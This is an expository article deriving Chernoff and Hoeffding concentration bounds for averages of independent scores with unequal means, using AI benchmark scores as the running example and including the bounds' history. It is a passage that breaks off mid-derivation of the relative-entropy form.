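# Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds for averages of scores with unequal means, and how far they let a sampled score be trusted

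## What does an average of sampled scores estimate?

Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds limit the probability that an average of independent measurements falls far from its expected value. Each measurement must lie within a known range, but the bounds assume nothing about the shape of its distribution. Computer scientists use them to analyse randomised algorithms and to decide how large a random sample of a big data set has to be. The bounds also apply to testing AI models, where the headline score is usually an average over many questions.

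### Scores, items and their means

Suppose a language model answers each of 1,000 test questions once and a grader marks 720 of the answers right and the rest wrong, so the developer reports 72%. Each question is an item, and the score on item i, written X_i, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Partial credit is also allowed, as long as every score lies between 0 and 1.) The reported 72% is the sample average X̄, the sum of the 1,000 scores divided by 1,000.

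That number would probably change if the developer ran the test again. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives results from three runs of each model on each benchmark, with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs. On one benchmark of 100 questions, though, the standard deviation between runs, a measure of typical scatter, averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2.

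Each question i has its own success probability, the item mean μ_i, which is the expected score on that item. Item means differ a great deal within one test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Most of those item means are presumably near 1 or near 0, but five attempts aren't enough to be sure, because a problem with an item mean of 0.9 yields five passes in a row 59% of the time.

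The average mean μ̄ is the average of the 1,000 item means. Suppose that 500 of the questions have an item mean of 0.99, another 300 have 0.6 and the last 200 have 0.2. Then μ̄ = (495 + 180 + 40)/1,000 = 0.715. The developer sees a score of 0.72 but can't observe 0.715 directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes each item's observed score as the item's own mean plus a random part that averages zero. He then considers a wider target, the mean over an imagined larger collection of questions. The basic bounds concern μ̄, the score the model would average over endless reruns of these same 1,000 questions.

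The average mean depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself. One setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. In an example from Miller, the item means for a set of true/false questions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 at the ordinary temperature, so their average is 2/3. At temperature zero, every item mean above 1/2 becomes 1 and every one below 1/2 becomes 0, which raises the average to 3/4. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes the scatter between runs but also changes the quantity the developer is measuring.

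### Expectation, variance and independence

The expectation, or expected value, of a random quantity X is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability:

E[X] = Σ x · Pr[X = x]

The expected value of a right-or-wrong score is 1 × μ_i + 0 × (1 − μ_i) = μ_i. A single attempt at a question with an item mean of 0.6 scores either 1 or 0, so it never shows that mean. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark built on repeated runs, distinguishes a system that is reliably correct from one that is "correct only in expectation". The best model in its tests beat its nearest competitor in only 88% of head-to-head runs.

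The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, E[Σ a_i X_i] = Σ a_i E[X_i], whether or not the X_i are independent (Doerr, 2018, *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics*). Setting every a_i to 1/1,000 gives E[X̄] = μ̄, so the sample average estimates the average mean with no tendency to be too high or too low, even when the item means differ.

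How far X̄ strays on a given run depends on its variance, the expected squared distance from the mean:

Var[X] = E[(X − E[X])²] = E[X²] − E[X]²

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the score. A right-or-wrong score has variance μ_i(1 − μ_i), which is 0.0099 for an item mean of 0.99 and 0.24 for an item mean of 0.6. The maximum is 1/4, at an item mean of one half. Partial credit can't push the variance any higher. A score between 0 and 1 satisfies X² ≤ X, so E[X²] ≤ μ, and therefore

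Var[X] ≤ μ − μ² = 1/4 − (μ − 1/2)² ≤ 1/4.

Two scores are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. For right-or-wrong scores, this means that the chance of getting both items right is μ_1 × μ_2. A model that is weak at geometry can do badly on all the geometry questions and still have independent scores, because the item means already reflect the weakness. Independence requires only that, with those means fixed, doing well or badly by chance on one question doesn't affect the next. Using a fresh session for every question makes that plausible.

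Textbooks often assume that the measurements are "independent and identically distributed", so that every measurement also follows the same probability distribution. For right-or-wrong scores, this would require all 1,000 item means to be equal, which is not believable for a real test. *Chernoff-Hoeffding Inequality and Applications* (Phillips, 2012) gives both theorems for identically distributed variables and theorems for variables that are merely independent. The second kind is enough here, because it requires only independence and a known range for each variable.

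Independence also makes variances add, because the covariance of two independent scores, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is zero. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so for n independent scores in [0,1]

Var[X̄] = (1/n²) Σ Var[X_i] ≤ (1/n²) × n/4 = 1/(4n).

With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of the sample average is therefore at most 1.6 points. It is about 1.0 for the mix of questions above, where half are nearly certain. With 100 questions the maximum is 5 points. *Jais 3* reports a standard deviation of 4.2 points on its 100-question benchmark, which is close to that maximum, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

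### From tail bounds to confidence intervals

A tail bound is an upper limit on the probability that a random quantity lands far from its expectation. An upper deviation, X̄ ≥ μ̄ + t, makes the model look better than it is, and a lower deviation, X̄ ≤ μ̄ − t, makes it look worse. Someone who has to show that a model is accurate enough for a job needs to worry only about upper deviations and can use a one-sided bound. A two-sided bound covers both, |X̄ − μ̄| ≥ t. Since the sample average X̄ can't be too high and too low on the same run, the two probabilities add, so a limit of 2.5% on each side gives 5% overall. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* derives the two-sided bound from the one-sided one this way, which doubles the bound.

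Suppose t is large enough that Pr[|X̄ − μ̄| ≥ t] ≤ α, where α is the failure probability the developer is willing to accept. Since X̄ is within t of μ̄ exactly when μ̄ is within t of X̄, the interval from X̄ − t to X̄ + t misses μ̄ with probability at most α. This is a confidence interval with half-width t and confidence level 1 − α, so α = 0.05 gives a 95% confidence interval.

The coverage of such an interval is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains its target. If the developer ran the whole test 10,000 times, the average mean would stay at 0.715, while the sample average might be 0.72, then 0.709, then 0.731, and the interval would move with it. A 95% interval would contain 0.715 in about 9,500 or more of those runs. Intervals from tail bounds often have higher coverage than their stated level, because the bound is an upper limit on the failure rate and the true rate may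 be much lower.

Before the test, a 95% confidence interval has at least a 95% probability of containing the average mean. Once a run has given an interval, say from 0.67 to 0.77, both of its ends are fixed numbers. The average mean is also fixed, so the probability that it lies between them is either 0 or 1, though most people read the interval as giving a probability of 95%. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, illustrated this in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) with the thousandth decimal of π. He did not know the digit, but it was not a random variable because no experiment could change its value.

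A program that guesses at random on 1,000 four-option questions has an average mean of exactly 0.25. Nearly all runs produce an interval that contains 0.25, but a lucky run might produce 0.26 to 0.32, and nobody who knew the program was guessing would put a 95% probability on that interval being right. Knowledge from outside the test changes what it is reasonable to believe, but it does not change the confidence level. To attach a probability to the target itself, an analyst has to add an assumption about which values were plausible before the test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, uses the standard term for this assumption, a prior distribution.

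Training does little to prevent the misreading. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval. About 2% marked all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. The questionnaire is strict enough to count "we can be 95% confident" as an error, and at least one later team criticised it on methodological grounds. Still, the other studies in the review found similar problems across several countries and professions.

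### Two first bounds: Markov and Chebyshev

What remains is to find a t that works. The starting point is Markov's inequality, which applies to any random quantity X that is never negative. For every λ > 0, Doerr's proof fits in two lines:

E[X] = Σ x · Pr[X = x] ≥ Σ_{x ≥ λ} x · Pr[X = x]
≥ Σ_{x ≥ λ} λ · Pr[X = x] = λ · Pr[X ≥ λ]

The first line drops the terms with x below λ, none of which is negative. The second replaces each remaining x by the smaller number λ. Dividing by λ gives

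Pr[X ≥ λ] ≤ E[X]/λ.

Markov's inequality is almost useless when applied directly to a test score. If μ̄ is 0.7, the chance of a sample average of 0.8 or more is at most 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%, however many questions the test has. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because it is exact when X̄ equals 0.8 with probability 0.875 and 0 otherwise, which gives an expectation of 0.7. Scores that behave this way must rise and fall together, so they can't be independent, but Markov's inequality doesn't assume independence.

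Chebyshev's inequality does better by applying Markov's to a different quantity. The squared distance (X − E[X])² is never negative, and its expectation is the variance. It reaches t² exactly when X lies at least t from its mean, so

Pr[|X − E[X]| ≥ t] = Pr[(X − E[X])² ≥ t²] ≤ Var[X]/t².

For the sample average of n independent scores in [0,1], the variance is at most 1/(4n), and so

Pr[|X̄ − μ̄| ≥ t] ≤ 1/(4nt²).

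The developer doesn't know the item means and can't compute the true variance, so they use the worst case of 1/4 per score. For 1,000 questions, the chance of an error of 5 points or more is then at most 1/(4 × 1,000 × 0.0025) = 10%. In the invented mix of items, the true variance would have given a bound of 4.4%. Doerr also gives a one-sided bound, Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of overshooting by 5 points or more to 1/(1 + 4nt²) = 1/11, or about 9%, only slightly below the two-sided 10%.

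Setting 1/(4nt²) equal to α gives t = 1/(2√(nα)). With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the half-width is 0.071, so the developer can report 72% with a guaranteed 95% interval from about 65% to 79%. This guarantee holds for any mix of item means, but the interval is wide and grows quickly as the developer asks for more certainty. At α = 0.001, the half-width is 0.5, and the interval runs from 22% to past 100%.

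*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes Chebyshev's inequality as fairly weak and most useful when the terms of a sum have only limited independence. The derivation above used independence only to make the covariance of each pair of scores zero, so answers that were merely pairwise independent would give the same interval. Hoeffding's inequality uses the much stronger assumption that all 1,000 answers are independent together, which gives a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in nt².

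## How is the exponential bound derived?

Chebyshev's inequality comes from applying Markov's inequality to the square of a deviation, and Hoeffding's comes from applying it to an exponential of the deviation. Most of the proof of Hoeffding's inequality consists of bounding the expected value of that exponential. Textbooks call results of this type Chernoff bounds, after the statistician Herman Chernoff.

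As before, there are n independent scores between 0 and 1. Let S be their sum, so that E[S] = nμ̄. The sample average is at least μ̄ + t if and only if S − nμ̄ ≥ nt. For the developer with 1,000 questions and t = 0.05, that means at least 50 more right answers than expected.

### Replacing the event with an exponential

Let I equal 1 on runs where S − nμ̄ ≥ nt and 0 on all other runs. Statisticians call such a variable an indicator, and its expected value is the probability of the event, just as for a right-or-wrong score. For every number h above 0,

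I ≤ e^{h(S − nμ̄ − nt)}.

There are only two cases to check. On a run where the event happens, the exponent is zero or positive, so the right side is at least 1. On any other run I is 0, and an exponential is always positive. Taking expectations of both sides keeps the inequality, and the constant e^{−hnt} comes out in front:

Pr[X̄ ≥ μ̄ + t] ≤ e^{−hnt} · E[e^{h(S − nμ̄)}].

This inequality holds for any random variable, bounded or not, provided the expectation on the right is finite. Wellner's *The Cramér–Chernoff method* states it in this general form, then makes it useful by choosing the h that minimizes the right side, which is possible because the inequality is true for every positive h. The only restriction is that h can't depend on the scores, because the expectation treats it as a constant.

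The expected value of e^{hX}, as a function of h, is the moment generating function of X. The name comes from the power series of the exponential. For a centred score Y = X − μ, whose mean is zero, the series is

E[e^{hY}] = 1 + h·E[Y] + (h²/2)·E[Y²] + (h³/6)·E[Y³] + …
= 1 + (h²/2)·Var[X] + (h³/6)·E[Y³] + …

The moment generating function contains the variance, which is all that Chebyshev's inequality uses, and all the higher moments. The method works because the term in h has vanished. For small h, the expectation rises above 1 only in proportion to h², while the factor e^{−ht} falls below 1 in proportion to h, so a small enough h always gives a bound below 1.

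Some unbounded quantities have no moment generating function. If the chance that a model's answer time X exceeds x seconds falls off like 1/x³, the variance is finite and Chebyshev's inequality applies. But e^{hx} grows so much faster than x³ that E[e^{hX}] is infinite for every positive h. For a test score X of at most 1, e^{hX} can't exceed e^h, so the expectation is finite.

### One factor per item

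Since nμ̄ is the sum of the item means, S − nμ̄ is the sum of the centred scores X_i − μ_i. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent scores the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

E[e^{h(S − nμ̄)}] = E[Π e^{h(X_i − μ_i)}] = Π E[e^{h(X_i − μ_i)}].

The last equality uses the rule E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which also made the covariances zero in the derivation of Chebyshev's bound. Here the rule applies n − 1 times, splitting one factor off the product each time, so each score must be independent of all the others taken together.

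Pairwise independence isn't enough to factor the expectation. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly with probability 1/2 each, independently, and gets a third right exactly when the first two results agree. Any two of the three results are independent, but the chance of three right answers is 1/4, not the 1/8 that full independence would give. With h = 1, the expected value of e^S is 7.06, but the product of the three separate expectations is only 6.43, so a bound built on that product could be false.

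The bound now has one factor for each item:

Pr[X̄ ≥ μ̄ + t] ≤ Π ( e^{−ht} · E[e^{h(X_i − μ_i)}] ).

*Herman Chernoff (1923-2026)* (2026), a post by a theoretical computer scientist on the blog Computational Complexity, identifies this factorisation as the source of the exponential decay. With t = 0.1 and a good choice of h, each factor is at most about 0.98. The product of a hundred factors is then at most about 0.13, and the product of a thousand is less than two in a billion. Chebyshev's argument adds up n variances instead, and its bound on the same event falls only by a factor of ten when n goes from 100 to 1,000.

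### A straight line above the curve

The developer still can't evaluate the factors, because they depend on the unknown distribution of each score. For a right-or-wrong score with mean μ, at least, the calculation is short:

E[e^{hX}] = (1 − μ)·e^0 + μ·e^h = 1 − μ + μe^h.

With partial credit, X could have any distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The proof handles this with a picture. Plot e^{hx} for x between 0 and 1, then draw the straight line joining the two ends of the curve, at height 1 on the left and e^h on the right. The curve bends upwards everywhere (its second derivative, h²e^{hx}, is positive), so it lies on or below the line:

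e^{hx} ≤ (1 − x) + x·e^h for every x from 0 to 1.

At h = 0.4 and x = 0.5, for instance, the curve is at 1.221 and the line at 1.246. Putting the random score X in place of x and taking expectations gives

E[e^{hX}] ≤ 1 − μ + μe^h.

The right side depends on the score's distribution only through its mean μ, and it equals the moment generating function of a right-or-wrong score with that mean. So among all scores between 0 and 1 with a given mean, the right-or-wrong score has the largest moment generating function, and a bound derived from that function also holds for scores with partial credit.

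### Hoeffding's lemma

The next step removes the mean as well. Multiplying both sides by e^{−hμ} centres the score, and the logarithm of the result is

L(h) = ln(1 − μ + μe^h) − hμ, so that E[e^{h(X − μ)}] ≤ e^{L(h)}.

The aim is to show that L(h) is at most h²/8, whatever μ is. Write

q(h) = μe^h / (1 − μ + μe^h).

This is a number between 0 and 1 that equals μ when h is 0. Differentiating L once gives L′(h) = q(h) − μ. Differentiating again, by the quotient rule, gives

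L″(h) = μ(1 − μ)e^h / (1 − μ + μe^h)² = q(h)·(1 − q(h)).

The product q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, by the same inequality that capped the variance of a right-or-wrong score. Both L(0) and L′(0) are zero. By Taylor's theorem there is some number θ between 0 and h for which

L(h) = L(0) + h·L′(0) + (h²/2)·L″(θ) = (h²/2)·L″(θ) ≤ h²/8.

(A reader who prefers integration to Taylor's theorem can start from L″ ≤ 1/4 and integrate twice from zero, which gives L′(h) ≤ h/4 and then L(h) ≤ h²/8.) So for every score between 0 and 1,

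E[e^{h(X − μ)}] ≤ e^{h²/8}.

This is Hoeffding's lemma for a range of length 1. It also holds for negative h, since its proof doesn't depend on the sign of h.

A score with some other range, from a to b, needs only a change of units. The rescaled score U = (X − a)/(b − a) lies between 0 and 1, and h(X − μ) equals h(b − a) times the centred U. Applying the lemma to U with h(b − a) in place of h gives the general form

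E[e^{h(X − μ)}] ≤ e^{h²(b−a)²/8}.

If we multiply the probability of a right answer on a right-or-wrong score by e^h, then divide both probabilities by their new total so that they again add up to 1, the new success probability is q(h) and the variance of the reweighted score is L″(h). Harald Cramér (1938) based his proof in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* on this reweighting, which works for general distributions. For any X between 0 and 1, the second derivative of ln E[e^{hX}] is the variance of the reweighted X. Reweighting keeps X between 0 and 1, so that variance is still at most 1/4. This proves the lemma without the straight line, though the line also shows which scores are the worst case.

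Now take one item with μ = 0.3, and let h = 0.4. Since e^{0.4} is about 1.4918, the straight line gives

E[e^{0.4X}] ≤ 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.4918 = 1.1475.

Multiplying by e^{−0.12}, or 0.8869, centres it and gives about 1.0178. The lemma's upper bound is e^{0.16/8} = e^{0.02}, or about 1.0202. The bound is larger only because the lemma replaces the second derivative, q(1 − q), with 1/4. As h goes from 0 to 0.4, q rises from 0.30 to 0.39 and q(1 − q) rises from 0.21 to 0.238.

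For an item with mean 0.5, the straight line gives 1.0201 and the lemma gives 1.0202. For an item with mean 0.01, the straight line gives 1.0009 and the lemma gives 1.0202. The lemma is therefore a good approximation for items a model gets right about half the time, but a crude one for items it almost always or almost never gets right.

### Choosing h

With the lemma applied to every item, the bound becomes

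Pr[X̄ ≥ μ̄ + t] ≤ e^{−hnt} · (e^{h²/8})^n = e^{n(h²/8 − ht)}.

Completing the square shows where the exponent is smallest:

h²/8 − ht = (h − 4t)²/8 − 2t².

The squared term vanishes at h = 4t, which leaves Hoeffding's inequality:

Pr[X̄ ≥ μ̄ + t] ≤ e^{−2nt²}.

The best h depends only on t, not on the item means, so the developer can use the result without knowing them. Other values of h can also work. Both h = 2t and h = 6t give e^{−1.5nt²}, which still decays exponentially, and any h between 0 and 8t gives a bound below 1.

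For 1,000 questions and t = 0.05, the bound is smallest at h = 0.2. Each item's moment generating function is then at most e^{0.005}, so the product over all 1,000 items is at most e^5. The factor in front is e^{−0.2 × 50} = e^{−10}. The chance of getting at least 50 more right answers than expected is therefore at most e^{−5}, or 0.67%.

For a test of 100 items, each with mean 0.3, we can bound the probability that the sample average is at least 0.4 using t = 0.1 and h = 0.4, as in the example above. The bound is 10.7% with the straight-line figure of 1.0178 per item and 13.5% with the lemma's 1.0202. (Keeping the straight-line figure and choosing h afresh leads to the relative-entropy form of the bound, which gives 10.5% here.) The exact probability is about 2%, so most of the looseness comes from the first step, which replaced the indicator with an exponential curve, and only a little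 comes from the lemma.

Lower deviations need no new work. The reversed scores 1 − X_i also lie between 0 and 1 and are independent, and their average exceeds its own mean by t exactly when X̄ falls short of μ̄ by t. So Pr[X̄ ≤ μ̄ − t] is also at most e^{−2nt²}. Adding the two gives the two-sided version with its factor of 2:

Pr[|X̄ − μ̄| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^{−2nt²}.

For the developer's 1,000 questions, the chance of an error of 5 points or more in either direction is at most 2e^{−5}, about 1.3%. Chebyshev's inequality gave a bound of 10%.

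### Scores with other ranges

The same steps work when each score X_i has its own range, from a_i to b_i. Let C be the sum of the squared lengths, Σ(b_i − a_i)², and ask for the chance that the sum S exceeds its expectation by s or more. The lemma puts the exponent at h²C/8 − hs, which is smallest at h = 4s/C. The result is the general inequality as MathWorld states it:

Pr[S − E[S] ≥ s] ≤ e^{−2s²/C},

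and, for deviations in both directions,

Pr[|S − E[S]| ≥ s] ≤ 2e^{−2s²/C}.

Substituting s = nt gives the bound Pr[X̄ ≥ μ̄ + t] ≤ e^{−2n²t²/C} for the sample average. When every range has length 1, C = n and the bound reduces to the earlier form.

The general form matters when some items carry more weight than others. Suppose 900 questions are worth one point each and 100 longer tasks are worth up to five, for a maximum of 1,400 points. The sum of the squared ranges is then C = 900 × 1 + 100 × 25 = 3,400. The probability of an overshoot of 5% of the maximum, or 70 points, is at most e^{−9800/3400}, or 5.6%, compared with a bound of 0.67% for 1,000 equally weighted items. The weighted test gives the same bound as about 576 equally weighted items (1,400² divided by 3,400), because squaring the ranges makes the 100 long tasks account for almost three quarters of C.

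The ranges have to be set before the test from limits that the scores can't cross, not from the smallest and largest scores in the data. If an item gives 100 points once in 10,000 attempts and nothing otherwise, 1,000 attempts will usually produce only zeros, and the observed range will have length zero. A question that the model gets right 99.9% of the time still has a range of length 1, because a wrong answer remains possible. Only an item whose score is certain contributes nothing to C.

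### Where the exponential bound beats Chebyshev's

Both two-sided bounds depend on n and t only through nt². Chebyshev's is 1/(4nt²) and Hoeffding's is 2e^{−2nt²}. The table below compares them for 100 items. Its last column gives the exact probability when every item has mean 0.5, the case with the most scatter.

| Deviation t | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Exact, all means 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | above 1 | 0.37 |
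| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.057 |
| 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.0035 |
| 0.20 | 0.0625 | 0.0007 | 0.00008 |
| 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.00000003 | 0.000000001 |

For 100 items, Chebyshev's bound is slightly tighter than the exponential bound at t = 0.1. The two bounds are equal at nt² ≈ 1.08, a deviation of 10.4 points, where both are about 23%. Chebyshev's bound is therefore better only for failure probabilities above about 23%, and at the usual 5% the exponential bound is much tighter.

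Close to the mean, Hoeffding's inequality is weaker than Chebyshev's partly because of its factor of 2. Chebyshev's argument covers both directions with a single square, while the exponential argument needs a separate curve for each. For upper deviations alone, with 100 items and t = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 13.5%, and Cantelli's one-sided version of Chebyshev's gives 20%.

The exponential bound is tighter than Chebyshev's partly because of the curve that replaces the indicator of a large deviation. Take 100 items, each with mean 0.5, so that the number of right answers S has a standard deviation of 5, and let t = 0.2, a deviation of 20 answers. Chebyshev's argument replaces the indicator with (d/20)², where d is the number of right answers above or below the expected 50. On an ordinary run with d = 5, this equals 1/16, which is also its average over all runs and therefore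 the bound, 0.0625. Ordinary runs contribute nearly all of that average, although none of them is close to a deviation of 20. The exponential curve, with h = 0.8, equals e^{0.8 × (5 − 20)}, about six in a million, on a run with five answers too many. It is enormous on runs far beyond 20, but those almost never happen.

When t is small, the best h is also small, and the exponential curve is nearly flat. At t = 0.05, h is 0.2, and a run that lands exactly on the expected 50 still has the value e^{−1} = 0.37. The exponential can't separate unusual runs from ordinary ones when the deviation t is itself ordinary, and in that case the square gives a bound that is about as good or better.

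A middle option is to apply Markov's inequality to the fourth power of the deviation. Again for 100 items, this bounds the probability by 0.19 at t = 0.1 and 0.012 at t = 0.2. Higher powers give tighter bounds for large deviations but rely on more of the independence assumption. The exponential relies on all of it because its series contains every power.

No inequality that covers every mix of items could replace the 2 in the exponent 2nt² with a larger number. *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, Hoeffding's encyclopedia entry reprinted in his collected works in 1994, compares Chebyshev's bound with the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, the sum of many independent, identically distributed variables approximately follows the normal distribution. The normal probability of landing x or more standard deviations above the mean behaves like a constant times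 e^{−x²/2}/x when x is large, while Chebyshev's bound falls only like 1/x². For items with mean 0.5, a deviation of t is x = 2t√n standard deviations, so x²/2 is exactly 2nt². Hoeffding's bound lacks the division by x, which explains most of the remaining gap in the table. At t = 0.2, the bound is about eight and a half times the exact probability.

The blog post on Chernoff has a larger example, a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. It puts the chance of 2,500 heads or fewer in 10,000 flips below 10^{−18}. With t = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this chance by e^{−50}, about 2 × 10^{−22}, while Chebyshev's inequality with the worst-case variance bounds it by 1%.

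### Cramér, Chernoff, Rubin and Hoeffding

Cramér's interest in large deviations came from insurance, where the sum is a company's total claims. The central limit theorem describes the chance that a sum of n terms lies a fixed number of standard deviations above its mean as n grows. Cramér studied the case where the number of standard deviations grows with n, using the ratio of the true tail probability to the normal one. He pointed out that this ratio can't stay near 1 indefinitely, because a sum of bounded variables has zero probability of exceeding its largest possible value, while the normal probability is always positive. For example, a model can't score more than 100%, but a normal error bar can extend past it.

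Cramér assumed that E[e^{hX}] is finite for all h in some interval around zero, as it always is for bounded scores. His theorems approximate the tail probability of a sum of n identically distributed variables in the limit of large n, and the leading term decays exponentially in n. Because they are approximations, they don't guarantee a bound on that probability for a test with 100 items. Hugo Touchette, who translated Cramér's paper into English in 2018, notes that little work followed until around 1960.

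Chernoff didn't know of Cramér's work when he took up the problem. In 1951 he was visiting Stanford, where the statistics department had a contract with the US Office of Naval Research and scientists from the National Security Agency brought problems to the staff. His problem was to find the best way to decide between two possible distributions when the test had to use a sum of small whole numbers. While working through an example, he noticed that he had been using the central limit theorem far out in the tail, where it doesn't apply.

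*A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (Chernoff, 1952) is about how many observations one test needs to match the error rates of another. It also shows that the probability of a sum of n identically distributed variables being at most na behaves roughly like m^n, where m is the smallest value of the moment generating function of X − a. The quantity m^n is the product of factors from the derivation above, with all n factors equal and h set to the value that minimizes them. For the upper tail in the example of 100 items with mean 0.3 and a cut-off of 0.4, m is about 0.978.

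The short proof was not Chernoff's. In his memoir *A career in statistics* (2014), he recalls deriving upper and lower bounds with some effort, after which his colleague Herman Rubin claimed he could get them with much less work. Chernoff challenged him to do it, and Rubin produced the argument from Markov's inequality for the upper bound. Rubin's version was also the stronger result, since it holds for every n and Chernoff's held only in the limit. Bather (1996), in *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff*, has him explaining the missing credit: he had mentioned Rubin in the technical report but left him out of the published paper because the lemma seemed trivial. "Many things are only trivial once you know them," he added. (In that interview he calls it the lower bound and in the memoir the upper one. The argument from Markov's inequality gives an upper bound.)

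The lemma became famous through information theory. Others had criticised Claude Shannon, the field's founder, for using the central limit theorem for large deviations, and Chernoff's paper allowed him to correct his results. Computer scientists then took up what the memoir calls "the so-called Chernoff bound which was really Rubin's result". According to the memoir, Cramér's results were earlier, more elegant and more general, but they needed a condition that Chernoff's whole-number variables didn't meet. This was presumably the second of Cramér's two conditions, since bounded variables always satisfy the first. Touchette notes that modern versions of the theorem do without that condition.

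Cramér's and Chernoff's results don't give the inequality the developer needs, because they assume identically distributed variables and their exponents depend on the full distribution, which a tester doesn't know. Sergei Bernstein had already published some exponential inequalities for sums in Russian in the 1920s. Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 paper, first circulated in 1962 as an Institute of Statistics mimeo report, gives bounds that need only the ranges of the variables, or the ranges together with the mean or variance of the sum. The variables can have different distributions.

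## Why does the bound hold when every measurement has its own mean?

*A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations* (2025) states the bounds for variables with equal success probabilities, then adds that the upper bounds also hold for any independent variables between 0 and 1 with the same total mean.

The idea that an average settles near its mean even when the chances differ between trials is older than the exponential bounds. Chebyshev's 1846 paper *Démonstration Élémentaire d'une Proposition Générale de la Théorie des Probabilités* gave an elementary proof that, with enough trials, the share of successes almost certainly lies within any chosen distance of the mean of the chances. Poisson had already derived this law, and Jacob Bernoulli's law for equal chances is a special case.

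### Centring each score at its own mean

The derivation of Hoeffding's inequality does not require equal means. It measures each score from its own mean, and Hoeffding's lemma limits the factor for that item to e^{h²/8}, whatever μ_i is. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) proves the lemma only for variables with mean zero. Subtracting μ_i from X_i always gives such a variable, so the lemma applies to every item. The means do have to be fixed numbers, because a fault that shifts many of them together within one run makes the scores dependent.

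For the earlier mix of 1,000 questions, the lemma gives a much looser bound than the exact factors do. With h = 0.2, the best choice for t = 0.05, the exact factor is 1.0002 for a right-or-wrong item with mean 0.99, 1.0047 for one with mean 0.6 and 1.0033 for one with mean 0.2. The lemma's upper limit is 1.0050 for all of them. Multiplied over the 500, 300 and 200 items, the exact factors come to about 8.8, while the lemma's limit comes to e^5, or about 148. The bound on the probability of a 5-point overshoot is therefore 0.67% from the lemma and 0.04% from the exact factors. The developer doesn't know the item means, so they can only use the 0.67% bound.

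### Leaving the means in

A different proof keeps more information by not centring the scores. Write r = μ̄ + t for the score in question. Markov's inequality, independence and the straight line above the exponential curve give

Pr[X̄ ≥ r] ≤ e^{−hnr} · Π(1 − μ_i + μ_i e^h).

The item means are now inside the product, and the question is which set of means with average μ̄ makes the product largest. Take the logarithm of one factor, ln(1 + μ(e^h − 1)), as a function of μ. Its second derivative is

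−(e^h − 1)² / (1 + μ(e^h − 1))²,

which is negative, so the function is concave: its graph bends downwards. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average. The sum of the n logarithms is therefore at most n times the logarithm at μ̄, and

Π(1 − μ_i + μ_i e^h) ≤ (1 − μ̄ + μ̄e^h)^n,

with equality when all the means equal μ̄. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, gets the same step from the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which says that a product of n positive numbers is at most the nth power of their average.

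For example, when e^h = 1.5, two items with means 0.9 and 0.1 have factors of 1.45 and 1.05, and their product is 1.5225. For two items with mean 0.5, the product is 1.25² = 1.5625. This is less than 3% larger, but over 50 such pairs the difference compounds to a factor of 3.7.

What remains is to choose h. Setting the derivative of ln(1 − μ̄ + μ̄e^h) − hr to zero gives

μ̄e^h / (1 − μ̄ + μ̄e^h) = r.

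The left side is the reweighted success probability q(h) from the proof of Hoeffding's lemma, with μ̄ as the mean. The best h is thus the one that reweights a success probability of μ̄ into exactly r. Solving for e^h gives

e^h = r(1 − μ̄) / (μ̄(1 − r)),

and with this value 1 − μ̄ + μ̄e^h simplifies to (1 − μ̄)/(1 − r). Substituting both into the bound,

Pr[X̄ ≥ r] ≤ [ (μ̄/r)^r · ((1 − μ̄)/(1 − r))^{1−r} ]^n = e^{−n·D(r‖μ̄)},

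where D is the relative entropy,

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the first theorem of Hoeffding's 1963 paper. It holds for 0 < t < 1 − μ̄ and any mix of item means, whether items are scored right-or-wrong or with partial credit.

Relative entropy is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart. Mulzer shows why it appears in the bound, using right-or-wrong items with equal means. Suppose a model gets exactly 60 of 100 questions right. Its particular sequence of results has probability 0.6^60 × 0.4^40 if every item mean is 0.6 and 0.5^100 if every item mean is 0.5. The ratio of the first to the second is e^{100·D(0.6‖0.5)}, or about 7.5, and it is larger for sequences with more than 60 right answers. So every sequence with at least 60 right is at least about 7.5 times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.5. The total probability of these sequences under 0.6 can't exceed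 1, so under 0.5 it can't exceed e^{−100·D(0.6‖0.5)}, or about 13.4%.

### From relative entropy to 2nt²

The relative-entropy bound is never weaker than e^{−2nt²}. To see this, fix μ̄ and write f(t) = D(μ̄ + t‖μ̄). Then f(0) = 0, and

f′(t) = ln((μ̄ + t)/μ̄) − ln((1 − μ̄ − t)/(1 − μ̄)),

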